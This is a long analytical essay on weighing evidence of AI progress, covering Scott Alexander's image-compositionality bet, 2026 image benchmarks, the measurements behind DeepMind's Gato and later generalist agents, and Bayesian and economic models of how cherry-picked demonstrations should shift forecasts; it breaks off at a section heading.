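Alexander claimed victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google had agreed to run the prompts on Imagen, with robots in place of people, and Alexander counted the cat, the llama and the basketball as correct. Counting the basketball image was generous, since only a little hat showed that the robot was a farmer. Another Google model, Parti, got two prompts right and a third on its eleventh image, but only the first ten counted.

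Readers objected, and Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a company that employs people to rate AI outputs, had ten of its raters judge Imagen's pictures. Nine accepted the best cat picture, but only five accepted the best llama, and none thought any of the robots looked like a farmer.

Chen also showed raters pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. In the guesses that Chen published for the llama, one rater described the bell as around its neck and another as hanging from its snout, but nobody described it as on the tail. This check is useful because someone who has read the prompt expects a bell on the tail and may accept any round object nearby. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait.

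In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 forecasters still gave a combined probability of 90% that a model would win to Chen's satisfaction in 2023, but none did. In January 2024, Surge AI tested DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, another image generator, with five raters and ten images per prompt. Midjourney got none of its 50 images right. DALL-E 3 got 11 right and passed on two prompts, but needed three.

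DALL-E 3 got 11 of 50 images right, or 22%, which is by coincidence the same as DALL-E 2's score in the Harvard study. If every image had had a 22% chance of being correct, whatever the prompt, DALL-E 3 would have had a better than 99% chance of passing at least three of the five prompts. It passed fewer because nine of its 11 correct images were of the cat.

*Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a LessWrong post from late 2024, found only the stained-glass scene wrong. Alexander counted three of the five scenes as correct in Imagen 3 images from December 2024, because he also marked the fox scene wrong for its still-missing lipstick. Three would have been enough to win, but Alexander couldn't reach Chen to confirm the result and let the bet continue.

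Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* shows GPT-4o's images from 1 June 2025, which got all five scenes right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

Five first-try successes are much stronger evidence than the bet required. A model with a 55% success rate on such prompts would get five in a row only about one time in twenty, so GPT-4o's rate was probably higher than 55%.

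Marcus objected in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that developers can train on well-known examples, so those examples are a poor test of general ability. These prompts had been public for three years. But a reader who tried fresh variants reported that the free version of ChatGPT correctly drew a purple sphere on a red block on a blue block, and a horse riding a cowboy. It made many errors when asked to draw a woman writing with her left hand while her watch showed 3:20. Given these few trials, memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

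Alexander was right that ordinary progress would fix the flaws, and Vitor was wrong to think that these prompts might need human-level AI. But the fix took two to three years instead of a few months, and DALL-E 3 did not get all the prompts right. Alexander also gave GPT-4o a harder scene, in which a fox with lipstick and a basketball reads a newspaper while a raven on its shoulder holds a key. GPT-4o got some details wrong.

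### Image models in 2026

More recent tests used different prompts, so their results aren't directly comparable with Conwell and Ullman's. The leading models now do well on simple requests. In the human ratings published with *SANEval* (2026), OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and Google's Nano Banana both scored about 0.92 out of 1 on prompts about spatial relations. These scores summarise ratings on a five-point scale, so they don't mean that 92% of the images were fully correct.

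*LogicVal* (Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2026) also used prompts about coloured cubes, along with spheres and cylinders. Each prompt specified the number of objects and one or more conditions, such as every cube having a sphere behind it. Each model made one image per prompt, and two of the researchers checked the images by eye.

| Conditions in the prompt | Gemini-3-Pro-Image | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|
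| One | 85% | 58% |
| Three | 48% | 20% |
| Six | 20% | 0% |

Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image succeeded more than 90% of the time when given one condition about single objects, such as their colour or position. It succeeded 53% of the time on its hardest class, rules about every object that stands in some relation to another. Many of GPT-Image-2's failures were miscounts. When Abraham and colleagues ignored the total number of objects, its score with one condition rose from 58% to 83%. They ran GPT-Image-2 at a low-quality setting to save money, so its scores may understate what it can do.

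Left and right remain hard for image models when they depend on which way an object faces. For example, a person facing the viewer has their left hand on the right side of the picture. In *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (2026), models averaged about 64% when the camera's view defined left, right, front and back, but only 36 to 47% when the object's own orientation did. For the closed commercial models, the gap was over 40 percentage points on both left and right.

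Models with freely downloadable weights still struggle with negation, which caused the unwanted umbrellas of 2022. In *NegT2IBench*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) ran eleven model configurations on 4,800 prompts and made four images for each. Accuracy on colour fell from 85.0% for prompts like "a red cup" to 31.3% for prompts like "a non-red cup". For 41.5% of all the statements that the models got wrong, the image contained exactly what the prompt had ruled out. Elfatairy and colleagues define separate scores for the share of images that are right and the share of prompts with at least one right image in four, which distinguishes reliability from best-of-N success. They did not test the leading commercial models.

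Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) tested the limits of the best systems in *GenOlympiad*. Scores on GenEval, an older test of objects, counts and colours, had risen from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90. The researchers therefore worked with AI to write 801 prompts that they expected to be as hard as possible, such as 23 dice whose faces add up to 131, or a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. An automatic grader gave credit only if an image met every requirement, and left out images that it could not reliably mark. The best image model, Google's Nano Banana Pro (Gemini-3-Pro-Image), scored 23.9%.

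That is close to DALL-E 2's 22.2%, but DALL-E 2's score came from prompts about objects such as boxes and teacups. Like the critics' fourteen prompts, these 801 prompts measure performance where the authors expected failure.

Some failures occurred because the model didn't correctly work out what to draw. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9% on the original prompts and 33.0% when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote them first. Its score rose from 6.5% to 55.8% on prompts that required a hidden calculation, like the dice, but fell from 18.4% to 12.5% on spatial and 3D prompts. GPT-6 Astra, which drew each picture by writing code, scored 40.5% overall and 26.7% on the spatial prompts, though its pictures were less attractive.

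## What did Gato's 604 tasks measure?

Unlike the DALL-E 2 gallery, Gato's best-known result was a measurement that counted failures as well as successes. Reed and colleagues reported that one network passed 50% of "expert score" on more than 450 of 604 tasks. The figure is easy to misread because neither "task" nor "expert" has its everyday meaning here.

### One stream of tokens

Gato was a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models such as PaLM. A transformer reads a sequence of units called tokens and predicts the next one. In a language model the tokens are pieces of words, but Reed and colleagues turned everything else into tokens too:

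- Text: they split words into pieces and numbered the pieces from 0 to 31,999.
- Images: they cut each picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and fed in the squares row by row.
- Button presses: they used whole numbers from 0 to 1,023.
- Joint positions and torques (turning forces): they scaled each value to lie between −1 and 1, sorted it into one of 1,024 equal bins, and numbered the bins from 32,000 upwards. A torque of 0.5 falls in bin 768 and becomes token 32,768.

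For a game or a robot, the stream alternates between what the agent observed and what it did, with a separator after each observation, so choosing an action becomes the same kind of problem as choosing the next word.

The recordings of games and robots came mostly from specialists, which were programs that had each learned one task or a family of similar tasks, usually by trial and error. Gato never practised anything itself. It learned to predict what the specialist did next, and the team mainly gave it episodes in which the specialist had scored at least 80% of its best sustained level. For a sequence of tokens s₁ to s_L, training minimised

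−Σ m(l) · log p(s_l | s₁, …, s_{l−1}),

where p is the probability that Gato gave to the token that actually came next, and m(l) is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else. Gato was therefore penalised for failing to predict a button press, but not for failing to predict what the screen would show afterwards. Recordings of control tasks made up 85% of the training mix, and text and images made up the rest.

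Because many tasks look alike, DeepMind normally began each test run with part of a recording of a successful run to identify the task. Gato then produced its action one token at a time, a program converted the tokens into a button press or a torque, and the game or robot responded. The robot arm needed 20 commands a second, so DeepMind limited the network to 1.2 billion parameters.

### Half of an expert score

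The expert in "expert score" is the specialist program that supplied the training data. If random play earns R points on a task, the specialist earns E, and Gato earns G, Gato's expert score is (G − R) / (E − R). For example, if random play earns 100 points and the specialist earns 1,100, Gato needs an average of 600 points over 50 runs to reach 50%.

The French AI news site ActuIA reported that, according to DeepMind, Gato was better than human experts on 450 of the 604 tasks. In fact, the figure counted tasks on which Gato reached at least half of the expert's performance, and the expert was a program rather than a person. The paper's introduction was also imprecise because it listed outperforming humans at Atari games among Gato's abilities without saying how many games.

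Gato matched or beat the average human score on 23 Atari games, and on 11 of them it scored more than twice as much as the average person. Yet its average expert score on the main set of 51 Atari games was only 30.9%, because some of the specialists were far better than people. On seven of the games, the specialists were worse than the average person. An expert score therefore can't show how Gato compares with people unless the specialist's own score is known.

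Outsiders mostly don't know what Gato's 604 tasks measured. Szot, Mazoure and colleagues (2024) introduced a later agent from Apple in *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents*. They wanted to compare it with Gato on the Procgen video games but could not find the specialists' scores. They did compare the two on Atari, reporting 32.7 for their agent and 31 for Gato. That comparison looks unsound because their agent's score is relative to human scores, according to their appendix, while Gato's is relative to the specialists' scores.

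Of Gato's 604 tasks, 596 involve control. The other eight are collections of text and images, for which *A Generalist Agent* reports no scores. The control tasks come in families, some much larger than others.

| Family | Tasks | Gato's average expert score |
|---|---|---|
| DM Lab: moving around 3D rooms | 254 | 91.4% |
| BabyAI: following instructions in a grid world | 46 | 93.2% |
| Meta-World: a simulated robot arm | 45 | 87.0% |
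| Modular RL: walking figures with various limbs removed | 38 | 62.9% |
| DM Control Suite, given positions and speeds | 30 | 63.6% |
| DM Control Suite, given only images | 28 | 26.3% |
| Procgen: video games with varying levels | 16 | 60.8% |
| Atari, main set | 51 | 30.9% |
| Atari, second set | 28 | 57.8% |

DM Lab supplied 43% of the control tasks. Its levels test different skills, such as climbing stairs and using tools, but Reed and colleagues explain that 237 of them use almost the same map and differ mainly in things like wall colour and lighting. The total of 604 tasks can therefore make Gato seem broader than it is. Across the twelve task families for which the paper gives average scores, Gato averages about 76% if every task counts equally and about 65% if every family does.

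Gato did consistently well within some families of tasks. It scored more than half of the expert score on 44 of the 45 Meta-World tasks and more than 80% of it on nearly all BabyAI levels. It scored 75% on the hardest BabyAI level, while two earlier systems trained on that level alone scored 77% and 90%.

Gato did worse on Atari than a network of the same size that the team trained only on the 51 Atari games. That network beat the average human on 44 of the games, compared with Gato's 23. Reed and colleagues took this as a sign that a larger Gato would do better, which is plausible. But the result also means that, at this size, whatever Gato learned from its other tasks did not make up for the smaller share of its training that went to Atari.

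### The captions and dialogues

The evidence about language was much weaker than the evidence about control. The captions were an unselected sample, but the sample was tiny and nobody scored it. Reed and colleagues hand-picked the dialogues, though not only for good answers, since in one of them Gato named Marseille as the capital of France. Readers could see that Gato produced fluent sentences, but they had no measure of how often those sentences were false.

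The lack of a language score matters because the claim that Gato was general rested on its combination of language and control. Without language, Gato was an agent for games and simulated robots, and its performance on those was measured in great detail. Its language ability was what made it look like a step towards human-level AI.

### Tasks kept out of training

The control scores above all come from tasks Gato had trained on. To test whether it could learn new tasks, the team held out four from training: swinging up a pole on a cart, completing an assembly task with a simulated robot arm, collecting apples in the right order in a 3D room, and playing the Atari game Boxing.

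Ideally, Gato would have learned a new task from a demonstration in its prompt. But it could attend to only 1,024 tokens at once, and a single observation with an image could take up more than a hundred. Early trials of such prompts in new environments brought no significant improvement. The team therefore trained the network further, or fine-tuned it, on between one and 1,000 demonstrations of the new task. To save computing power, they used a version with 364 million parameters. They compared different kinds of earlier training with none.

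| Held-out task | Earlier training on everything | On the same family only | On text and images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | Best | Second best | No benefit |
| Assembly | Best, by a smaller margin | Second best | Harmful |
| Apples | No better than the same family | Close to the maximum score | Some benefit |
| Boxing | No benefit | No benefit | No benefit |

On the first two tasks, training on both different and similar tasks helped slightly more than training on similar tasks alone. This is evidence of transfer, and it counts against the view that Gato was merely a bundle of separate skills. On boxing, a network with no earlier training seemed to do best. Reed and colleagues suggest this is because the game looks too different from the rest of the data. However, training on other Atari games did not help either, so unfamiliar graphics are probably only part of the reason.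 Atari games also differ from one another in their controls and winning strategies.

The team tested each network every 100 steps of fine-tuning, smoothed the scores, and reported the highest. This is a mild form of best-of-N selection, and it slightly inflates all of these results. Comparisons between versions should still hold, because the team treated every version the same way.

### The robot arm

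DeepMind's web page showed the arm picking up a block and putting it down, and the paper reports how often this worked. The arm had to stack a red block on a blue one and ignore a green one. The team tested it on five sets of block shapes that were absent from the training data, with 200 attempts for each set. Gato succeeded 24.5% of the time on one set and 66.5% on another, while an existing system built only for stacking managed 23% and 66%. Overall, Gato, which also played Atari, performed about as well as the specialized system, but neither was very reliable.

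The team then changed the goal to stacking blue on green, which Gato had not been trained to do. They spent 2 hours and 45 minutes recording 500 demonstrations by hand and added some simulated ones. After fine-tuning, Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts.

This is the paper's most impressive result on generality, although the new task was closely related to the old one. A further test in simulation suggests that the benefit came from the stacking data. Networks trained only on stacking adapted to new shapes better overall than networks trained on everything, and training on text did not seem to help Gato control the robot.

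### Was only scale left?

Two days after the launch, Nando de Freitas, one of the paper's senior researchers, wrote on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" Marcus answered this declaration in Scientific American. The Next Web printed the whole thread, in which de Freitas used "scale" to mean more than size. De Freitas listed the remaining problems, including smarter memory, faster output, more kinds of input and "innovative data", and predicted that solving them would deliver human-level AI.

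The paper gave this view some support. Reed and colleagues trained networks of 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters, and performance rose with size. A LessWrong reader estimated that training Gato had cost about $49,000, against more than $11 million for PaLM, so its failures were weak evidence of what a large generalist could do. But the three-size comparison mostly measured tasks that the networks had trained on. Only the stacking experiments tested the effect of size on new tasks, and there the larger networks needed fewer demonstrations.

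De Freitas had been replying to an opinion piece in The Next Web that compared Gato to a games console storing 600 games and called it a set of narrow models bundled together. The comparison fits the boxing result but not the design, because Gato used the same weights for every task. It also doesn't fit the results for the pole and the blue block, where earlier training on other tasks helped.

In *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, Marcus objected that a strategy that solves some problems is not guaranteed to solve the rest. He also quoted Murray Shanahan, a DeepMind colleague of de Freitas, who saw "very little in Gato" to suggest that scaling alone would produce human-level generalisation. Shanahan's reading of the paper is the most careful, because he leaves open whether scaling would work and claims only that Gato was not much evidence for it. In a piece that Fortune (2025) published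 in February, Marcus still described about half a trillion dollars of investment as resting on the same unlikely premise.

### What later generalist agents found

One LessWrong reader called Gato an AGI below human level, and another said what it did was only mimicry. A third asked, more usefully, whether training on one task made Gato better at others. Researchers have since tested this much more thoroughly than DeepMind did in 2022.

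In their survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) stress that sharing one set of weights across games is different from playing a new game. They describe a study that compared 120 combinations of data volume, variety of games and model size. Greater variety helped with related games but did little for distant ones. Early in training, the models learned to handle the screen and controls, which helped almost everywhere. Later they learned about particular worlds, which helped only in those worlds and similar ones.

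Other results fit this pattern. In *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025), Hoepner, Kuric and van Hoof pooled recordings from agents with different sets of available moves and improved task completion by up to 42%, but all the agents operated in the same grid world. *SIMA 2* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's game-playing agent could do non-trivial tasks in Minecraft and ASKA, two games it had never trained on, though both involve exploring, gathering resources and building, as its training games did. In *D2E* (2025), a model that works out which keys a player is pressing reached nearly 28% accuracy on an unfamiliar 2D game after training on many games, compared with about 12% for a single-game model, but it was still wrong most of the time.

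Apple's agent is the closest comparison to Gato because it covered robot arms, household navigation, video games and phone apps. Szot and colleagues trained a small version on all of these domains and other versions on one domain each.

| Test | Trained on all domains | Trained on that domain only |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm following instructions (CALVIN) | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Picking up household objects | 57.0% | 54.5% |
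| BabyAI | 84.7% | 82.1% |
| Phone apps | 50.5% | 48.9% |
| Procgen games | 24.5% | 23.7% |

Mixed training did better in all five comparisons, which is unlikely to be luck. But repeated training runs typically differed by one to three points, so only the gain on the robot arm is clearly larger than that variation, and the mixture contained a lot of other robot-arm data. When the researchers trained the agent on pairs of domains, several of the added domains made it worse at BabyAI and at picking up objects.

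Apple got a much larger benefit from starting with a model that had already learned from huge numbers of ordinary images and texts. Without that start, success at picking up objects fell from 57% to 9%, and success on the robot arm fell from 48% to zero. This is transfer between very different activities, and Gato's experiments had shown little sign of it. The visual part of the model contributed more than the language part, perhaps because the tests involved unfamiliar scenes.

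*Being-H0.5* (2026) reports that robot specialists still have a slight edge over generalists, though its generalist sometimes won where tasks overlapped. Results for text-based agents are more encouraging. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents trained in one environment usually improved in unseen ones too, though by less. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how a computer terminal would respond to commands. The model's score rose from 32.8 to 47.0 on terminals and from 20.2 to 32.0 on web search, which it had not practised. Some of the improvement may come from learning what a prediction task requires, since the gains appeared within the first ten training steps.

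Training in one domain can also teach a model a default strategy that is wrong in another, as *Gym-V* (2026) found when it tested models on visual puzzles and games. Training on one many-turn game mostly brought small gains on others, and training on one of these games, FrozenLake, made a model worse at the number puzzle 2048.

Larger models tend to be slower, a problem Gato's designers had already met. In a test by Luo and colleagues, games kept running while the models computed their moves. The average score of GPT-5.6 Sol, a large general-purpose model, fell by 34.5 points to 17.6, while that of a game-playing model with 8 billion parameters fell by only 4.4 points to 29.5. De Freitas was right to list speed among the remaining problems.

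### The forecaster who moved from 2034 to 2026

A Metaculus question asked when a single AI system would pass a conversational Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences known as Winograd schemas, score at the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms. One forecaster had predicted 2034, when the community's forecast was 2042, but changed the prediction to 2026 in response to the news of Gato.

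The forecaster had doubted that anyone would bother to combine language and game-playing in one system, so they thought the question might stay open for years after each skill existed separately. Gato combined the two, and they concluded that this delay was no longer likely. Their reasoning did not depend on being impressed by the samples. They said they also deferred somewhat to the community, whose forecast was moving earlier too.

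This was a sound argument about the delay, because one working system is enough to show that a serious laboratory is interested in the combination and that it is feasible. Gato's weak transfer between tasks matters little here, because the question required one system with four skills, whether or not any skill helped another.

The size of the change is harder to defend. The expected date is roughly the date when all four skills exist plus the delay before someone combines them. Gato could remove the delay, but an eight-year change makes sense only if the forecaster already expected the skills by about 2026. If they had expected the skills in 2030, Gato should have moved their forecast to 2030 at the earliest. To move it further, they would have needed evidence that the skills were closer, and Gato offered little. Gato did easier tasks of the same general kinds as the ones in question, although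 the forecaster said it did exactly those tasks. Its conversation was often superficial or wrong, the paper reported no SAT or Winograd results, and Montezuma's Revenge was not among the 23 games on which it matched people.

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a February 2026 count by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. Mollick considered three of the four tests passed, each by a different model: GPT-3 on the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 on the SAT and GPT-4.5 on the Turing test. The Atari game was still outstanding. By that count, 2026 was a good guess for the language and mathematics, which improved through general-purpose language models rather than successors to Gato. Few developers of such models had a reason to work on the Atari game, so the delay that the forecaster had stopped worrying about may have been real.

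## How much should a chosen example move a forecast?

The forecaster who moved from 2034 to 2026 had a reason to pick an earlier date but no method for working out how much earlier. Probability theory has one, and it is easiest to use with odds. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1.

Evidence changes the odds by multiplying them:

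odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Suppose a medical test comes back positive for 90% of people with a disease and 9% of people without it. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10, so it raises the odds of disease from 1 to 3 to 10 to 3, a probability of about 77%. According to a University of Edinburgh guide, evidence changes the odds only through this ratio. A surprising or beautiful output therefore changes the odds only to the extent that it is more probable under one hypothesis than under the other.

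Likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, which makes the logarithm a convenient measure of evidence. According to *List of Properties*, a declassified paper on the method, Alan Turing measured evidence in decibans, or ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A ratio of 10 is 10 decibans, a ratio of 2 is about 3, and a ratio of 1 is 0.

### Six successes from an unknown number of tries

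Suppose a developer shows six correct outputs, as Google did with PaLM's six jokes. A viewer wants to know whether the system is strong (succeeds 80% of the time) or weak (succeeds 20% of the time).

If the developer made six random tries and all six succeeded, the likelihood ratio is (0.8 / 0.2)^6 = 4,096 in favour of "strong", which is close to proof.

Now suppose the developer made 20 tries and picked six good ones. The viewer has learned only that at least six of the 20 tries succeeded. For a system that succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least six successes in N independent tries is

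Σ C(N, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(N−j), summed from j = 6 to N,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j tries out of N. A strong system is almost certain to have six successes in 20 tries. A weak one averages four, and it reaches six or more about 20% of the time. The ratio drops from 4,096 to about 5. With 60 tries, a weak system averages 12 successes and nearly always has six to show, so the display is almost worthless.

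| Tries behind the six examples | Chance that a strong system has six to show | Chance that a weak system has six to show | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 26% | 0.006% | 4,096 |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 19.6% | 5.1 |
| 60 | over 99.9% | 98.8% | 1.01 |
| 6, 20 or 60, equally likely | 75% | 39% | 1.9 |

The second row doesn't assume that the other 14 tries failed. If the developer admitted that they had, the evidence would favour "weak" by 65,536 to 1, because each failure cancels one success and eight failures would be left over. The same six outputs can therefore be strong evidence for either hypothesis, depending on the results of the unseen tries.

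The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described the general problem in a 2007 essay, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, which imagines a clever arguer selling a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer makes only true statements but leaves some facts out. One of these statements is that the box has a blue stamp, which boxes with diamonds are more likely to have. The buyer should ask how likely the arguer was to find something favourable to say about an empty box. An arguer with sixty features to choose from would probably find something.

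The last row of the table is for a viewer who doesn't know the number of tries and thinks 6, 20 and 60 equally likely. The viewer has to average the chances of having six successes for each kind of system first and then divide, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.9. Averaging the three likelihood ratios instead would wrongly give about 1,367. The possibility of 60 tries dominates because it accounts for 83% of a weak system's total chance of having six successes.

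For the same reason, even a modest suspicion of heavy selection removes most of the evidence. Suppose a viewer is 90% sure that the developer showed every try, but sees a 5% chance that the six successes were picked from 20 tries and a 5% chance that they were picked from 60. The likelihood ratio is then only 5.7, compared with 4,096 for a viewer who is certain that every try was shown. It falls so far because a weak system almost never succeeds six times out of six, so if the system is weak, selection is a much more likely explanation for the six successes.

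### From the system to the date

A forecaster cares about the system mainly as evidence about timelines. Say that timelines are "short" if advanced AI arrives before a fixed date such as 2035, and "long" otherwise. A strong system in 2022 would be more likely if timelines were short, but one could easily exist even if they were long, since a program can be good at pictures or jokes decades before any program can do most intellectual work. Suppose the probability that the system is strong is 0.7 if timelines are short and 0.4 if they are long.

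A perfect test that found the system strong would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75 on the question of dates. More correct outputs could not raise this ratio. Someone who started at 25% for short timelines would move to about 37%.

The six chosen examples, with the number of tries unknown, move the forecast less than the perfect test does. If timelines are short, the chance of seeing them is 0.7 × 0.754 + 0.3 × 0.395 = 0.646. If timelines are long, it is 0.4 × 0.754 + 0.6 × 0.395 = 0.538. The ratio is 1.2, which raises the forecaster's probability of short timelines from 25% to about 29%. In Turing's units, the perfect test provides 2.4 decibans of evidence and the six examples provide 0.8, a third as much.

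Disclosing the number of tries would help a good deal even if the developer still picked the outputs. When the forecaster knows that the six outputs came from 20 tries, the ratio on dates is about 1.47 and the probability rises to 33%, which is over two-thirds of the perfect test's effect in decibans. Raising the ratio on the system's strength from 5 to 4,096 adds only four percentage points to the forecast, because once a forecaster is fairly sure that the system is strong, the remaining uncertainty is about what a strong system implies.

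Under the same assumptions, a forecaster who knew that a developer had tried and failed to find six good outputs should lower their forecast from 25% to about 20%. Few people make this adjustment, since developers seldom announce such failures. But someone who raises their forecast for every gallery and never lowers it when one is missing will drift towards short timelines whatever the truth is.

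### The assumptions that matter

The figures of 0.7 and 0.4 limit how far even a perfect test can move the forecast. If they were 0.9 and 0.1, a perfect test would have a ratio of 9 and would raise the forecast from 25% to 75%. The six chosen examples would still have a ratio of only about 1.7 and would raise it to 36%. A forecaster who thinks today's system is very tightly linked to advanced AI therefore loses more evidence to selection and has more reason to wait for a proper test.

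The size of the update also depends on how often the weak system is assumed to succeed. The calculation compared success rates of 80% and 20%, but in 2022 many people would have expected a machine to explain a new joke far less than 20% of the time. If the weak system succeeded only 5% of the time, it would almost never have six successes in 20 tries, and would have six in 60 tries only 8% of the time. The likelihood ratio of the six examples would rise from 1.9 to about 29, and the forecaster would move from 25% to 36%, almost as far as after a perfect test. A large reaction to a few chosen examples is therefore defensible for someone who expected near-total failure, but much less so for someone who already knew that such systems worked some of the time.

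The number of tries should not depend on how the tries are going. A developer might instead keep trying until there are six successes. A strong system would need between seven and eight tries on average and a weak one would need 30, but both would end up with six successes, so seeing only the successes would give a likelihood ratio of 1. All the information is in the number of tries. Each extra failure divides the odds that the system is strong by four, so a viewer who learned that it took eight tries should be confident in the system, and one who learned that it took 12 should not change their mind.

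Finally, the tries must be drawn at random from the tasks the viewer cares about. A developer who knows that a weak system is always good at puns can try it on six puns and truthfully report six successes out of six. The ratio of 4,096 would then apply only to puns. This kind of selection is hard to quantify because it happens when someone decides what to try, so it leaves no discarded outputs.

### Against a very rare success, selection matters less

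Suppose a developer runs a system 100 times on some task and shows one success. If the system succeeds only once in a thousand tries, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. If it succeeds 80% of the time, at least one success is virtually certain. The chosen example therefore favours the higher success rate by about 10 to 1, even though the developer may have thrown away 99 outputs.

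The ratio eventually approaches 1 as the example is selected from more tries. It would be 800 with one random try, but it is about 1.6 with 1,000 tries and close to 1 with 5,000.

A forecaster can get a rough answer without the full formula by multiplying the number of tries by the success rate the system would have if it were weak. The result is the number of successes to expect from a weak system, and if it is well below the number shown, the examples are still informative. A system that succeeds 20% of the time should produce about 12 successes in 60 tries, twice as many as a developer needs to show six. A system that succeeds once in a thousand tries should average only 0.1 successes in 100 tries, so even one success would be informative.

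### When the best output tells more than a random one

So far every output has either passed or failed. Many outputs have degrees of quality, and for these, selection can have the opposite effect.

The economists Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen asked in *Strategic Sample Selection* (2021) whether someone learns more from the highest results in a large sample or from the same number of random ones. A working version of the paper describes one example, the agrégation, a French competitive examination for teachers. Candidates draw two subjects at random and present the one they prefer. The examiners see only the better performance, but they know it is the better of two.

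In the simplest version, an evaluator wants to learn a quantity θ, such as a candidate's ability, and observes x = θ + ε, where ε is random noise. The best of k draws has the largest of k noise terms, so it is too high on average. An evaluator who knows k and the shape of the noise can subtract the average excess. The value of the corrected figure as evidence then depends on how precise it is compared with a single random draw.

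How much a chosen example should move a forecast depends on the upper tail of the noise. Normal noise (the bell curve) thins out very fast at the top. The best of ten draws is nearly always high but hardly ever extreme, so it falls in a narrow range. Exponential noise has a floor and a long upper tail. The best of ten draws is then sometimes good and sometimes enormous, so it varies more than a single draw does.

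The table gives the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the best and the worst of ten draws when a single random draw has a standard deviation of 1. A smaller standard deviation is better for the evaluator.

| Shape of the noise | Random draw | Best of ten | Worst of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Exponential: a floor and a long upper tail | 1 | 1.24 | 0.10 |
| Exponential upside down: a ceiling and a long lower tail | 1 | 0.10 | 1.24 |

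Di Tillio and colleagues give an exact condition for when more selection helps. Let F(ε) be the probability that the noise is at most ε. More selection always helps if the logarithm of −log F(ε) is concave (curves downwards) and always hurts if it is convex (curves upwards). It is a straight line for the Gumbel distribution, F(ε) = exp(−exp(−ε)). Taking the best of k draws from a Gumbel distribution shifts the distribution up by log k without changing its shape, so an evaluator who knows k can subtract log k, and selection neither helps nor hurts.

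Di Tillio and colleagues prove that, with normal noise, the best draw reveals θ almost perfectly as the number of draws grows without limit. The six chosen examples instead became worthless as the number of tries grew, because they were scored pass or fail. Once a system has passed, further tries cannot produce a better pass, so strong and weak systems end up with identical displays. If judges scored explanations on an open-ended scale, the best of 60 from a strong system would usually beat the best of 60 from a weak one, and a viewer who knew that there had been 60 tries could use the score to help tell the systems apart. Demonstrations should therefore be better evidence of how good a system's best work is than of how often it does acceptable work.

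However, the evaluator has to know how many draws there were, and forecasters in 2022 mostly did not. In a 2018 version of the paper, Di Tillio and colleagues show that uncertainty about the number of draws tends to hurt the evaluator. With Gumbel noise, where known selection is harmless, any such uncertainty leaves the evaluator strictly worse off than knowing the number, because they can't tell whether an unexpectedly good result reflects high ability or many draws. With normal noise, the uncertainty does less harm. If there is an even chance that the evaluator is seeing one random draw or the better of two, they can still do better than with a draw known to be random, unless they were already strongly inclined to say yes.

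An evaluator who doesn't know that results were selected can occasionally benefit from the selection too. Suppose the noise is normal and the evaluator leans so strongly towards rejection that only a very high result will persuade them. Letting the researcher pick the better of two draws will rarely get a bad candidate accepted, but it will often get a good candidate accepted when its first draw fell just short. If the evaluator starts out evenly balanced, the extra wrong acceptances and the extra correct ones cancel exactly.

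AI demonstrations are often closer to pass or fail, and the results for that case are less favourable to selection. In an earlier paper, *Persuasion Bias in Science* (2017), the same economists study a researcher who tests a treatment on one patient in Milan and one in Copenhagen and reports only the better result. Each result is 0, 1 or 2, the sum of the patient's underlying health (0 or 1) and the treatment's effect in that city (0 or 1). If each health and effect value is decided by a coin flip, an unselected result of 2 from one city implies an average effect of 0.75 across both, compared with 0.71 if the evaluator knows it is the better of two. The same knowledge lowers the implied average from 0.5 to 0.375 for a result of 1, and from 0.25 to zero for a result of 0, because the treatment must then have had no effect in either city.

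Selection thus makes favourable results weaker evidence and unfavourable ones stronger. An evaluator who needs an average effect of about 0.7 before approving the treatment is worse off, because a favourable report now separates good treatments from mediocre ones less well. One who would approve it for almost any benefit is better off, because the rare report of 0 is now conclusive. The same is true of evidence about the 80% and 20% systems. One success in one random try favours the strong system by 4 to 1, but a success picked from two tries favours it by only 2.7 to 1. If the better of two tries is a failure, the evidence favours the weak system by 16 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 for a single failed try. A forecaster who needs a lot of persuading before moving to shorter timelines is worse off with selected examples, like the first evaluator.

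These results assume that every evaluator, except the one who suspects nothing, corrects for selection as well as possible. *Persuasion Bias in Science: An Experiment on Strategic Sample Selection* reports a laboratory test of such a model, in which people in the evaluator's role departed significantly from the predictions.

### Why a well-stocked sender shows the extreme case

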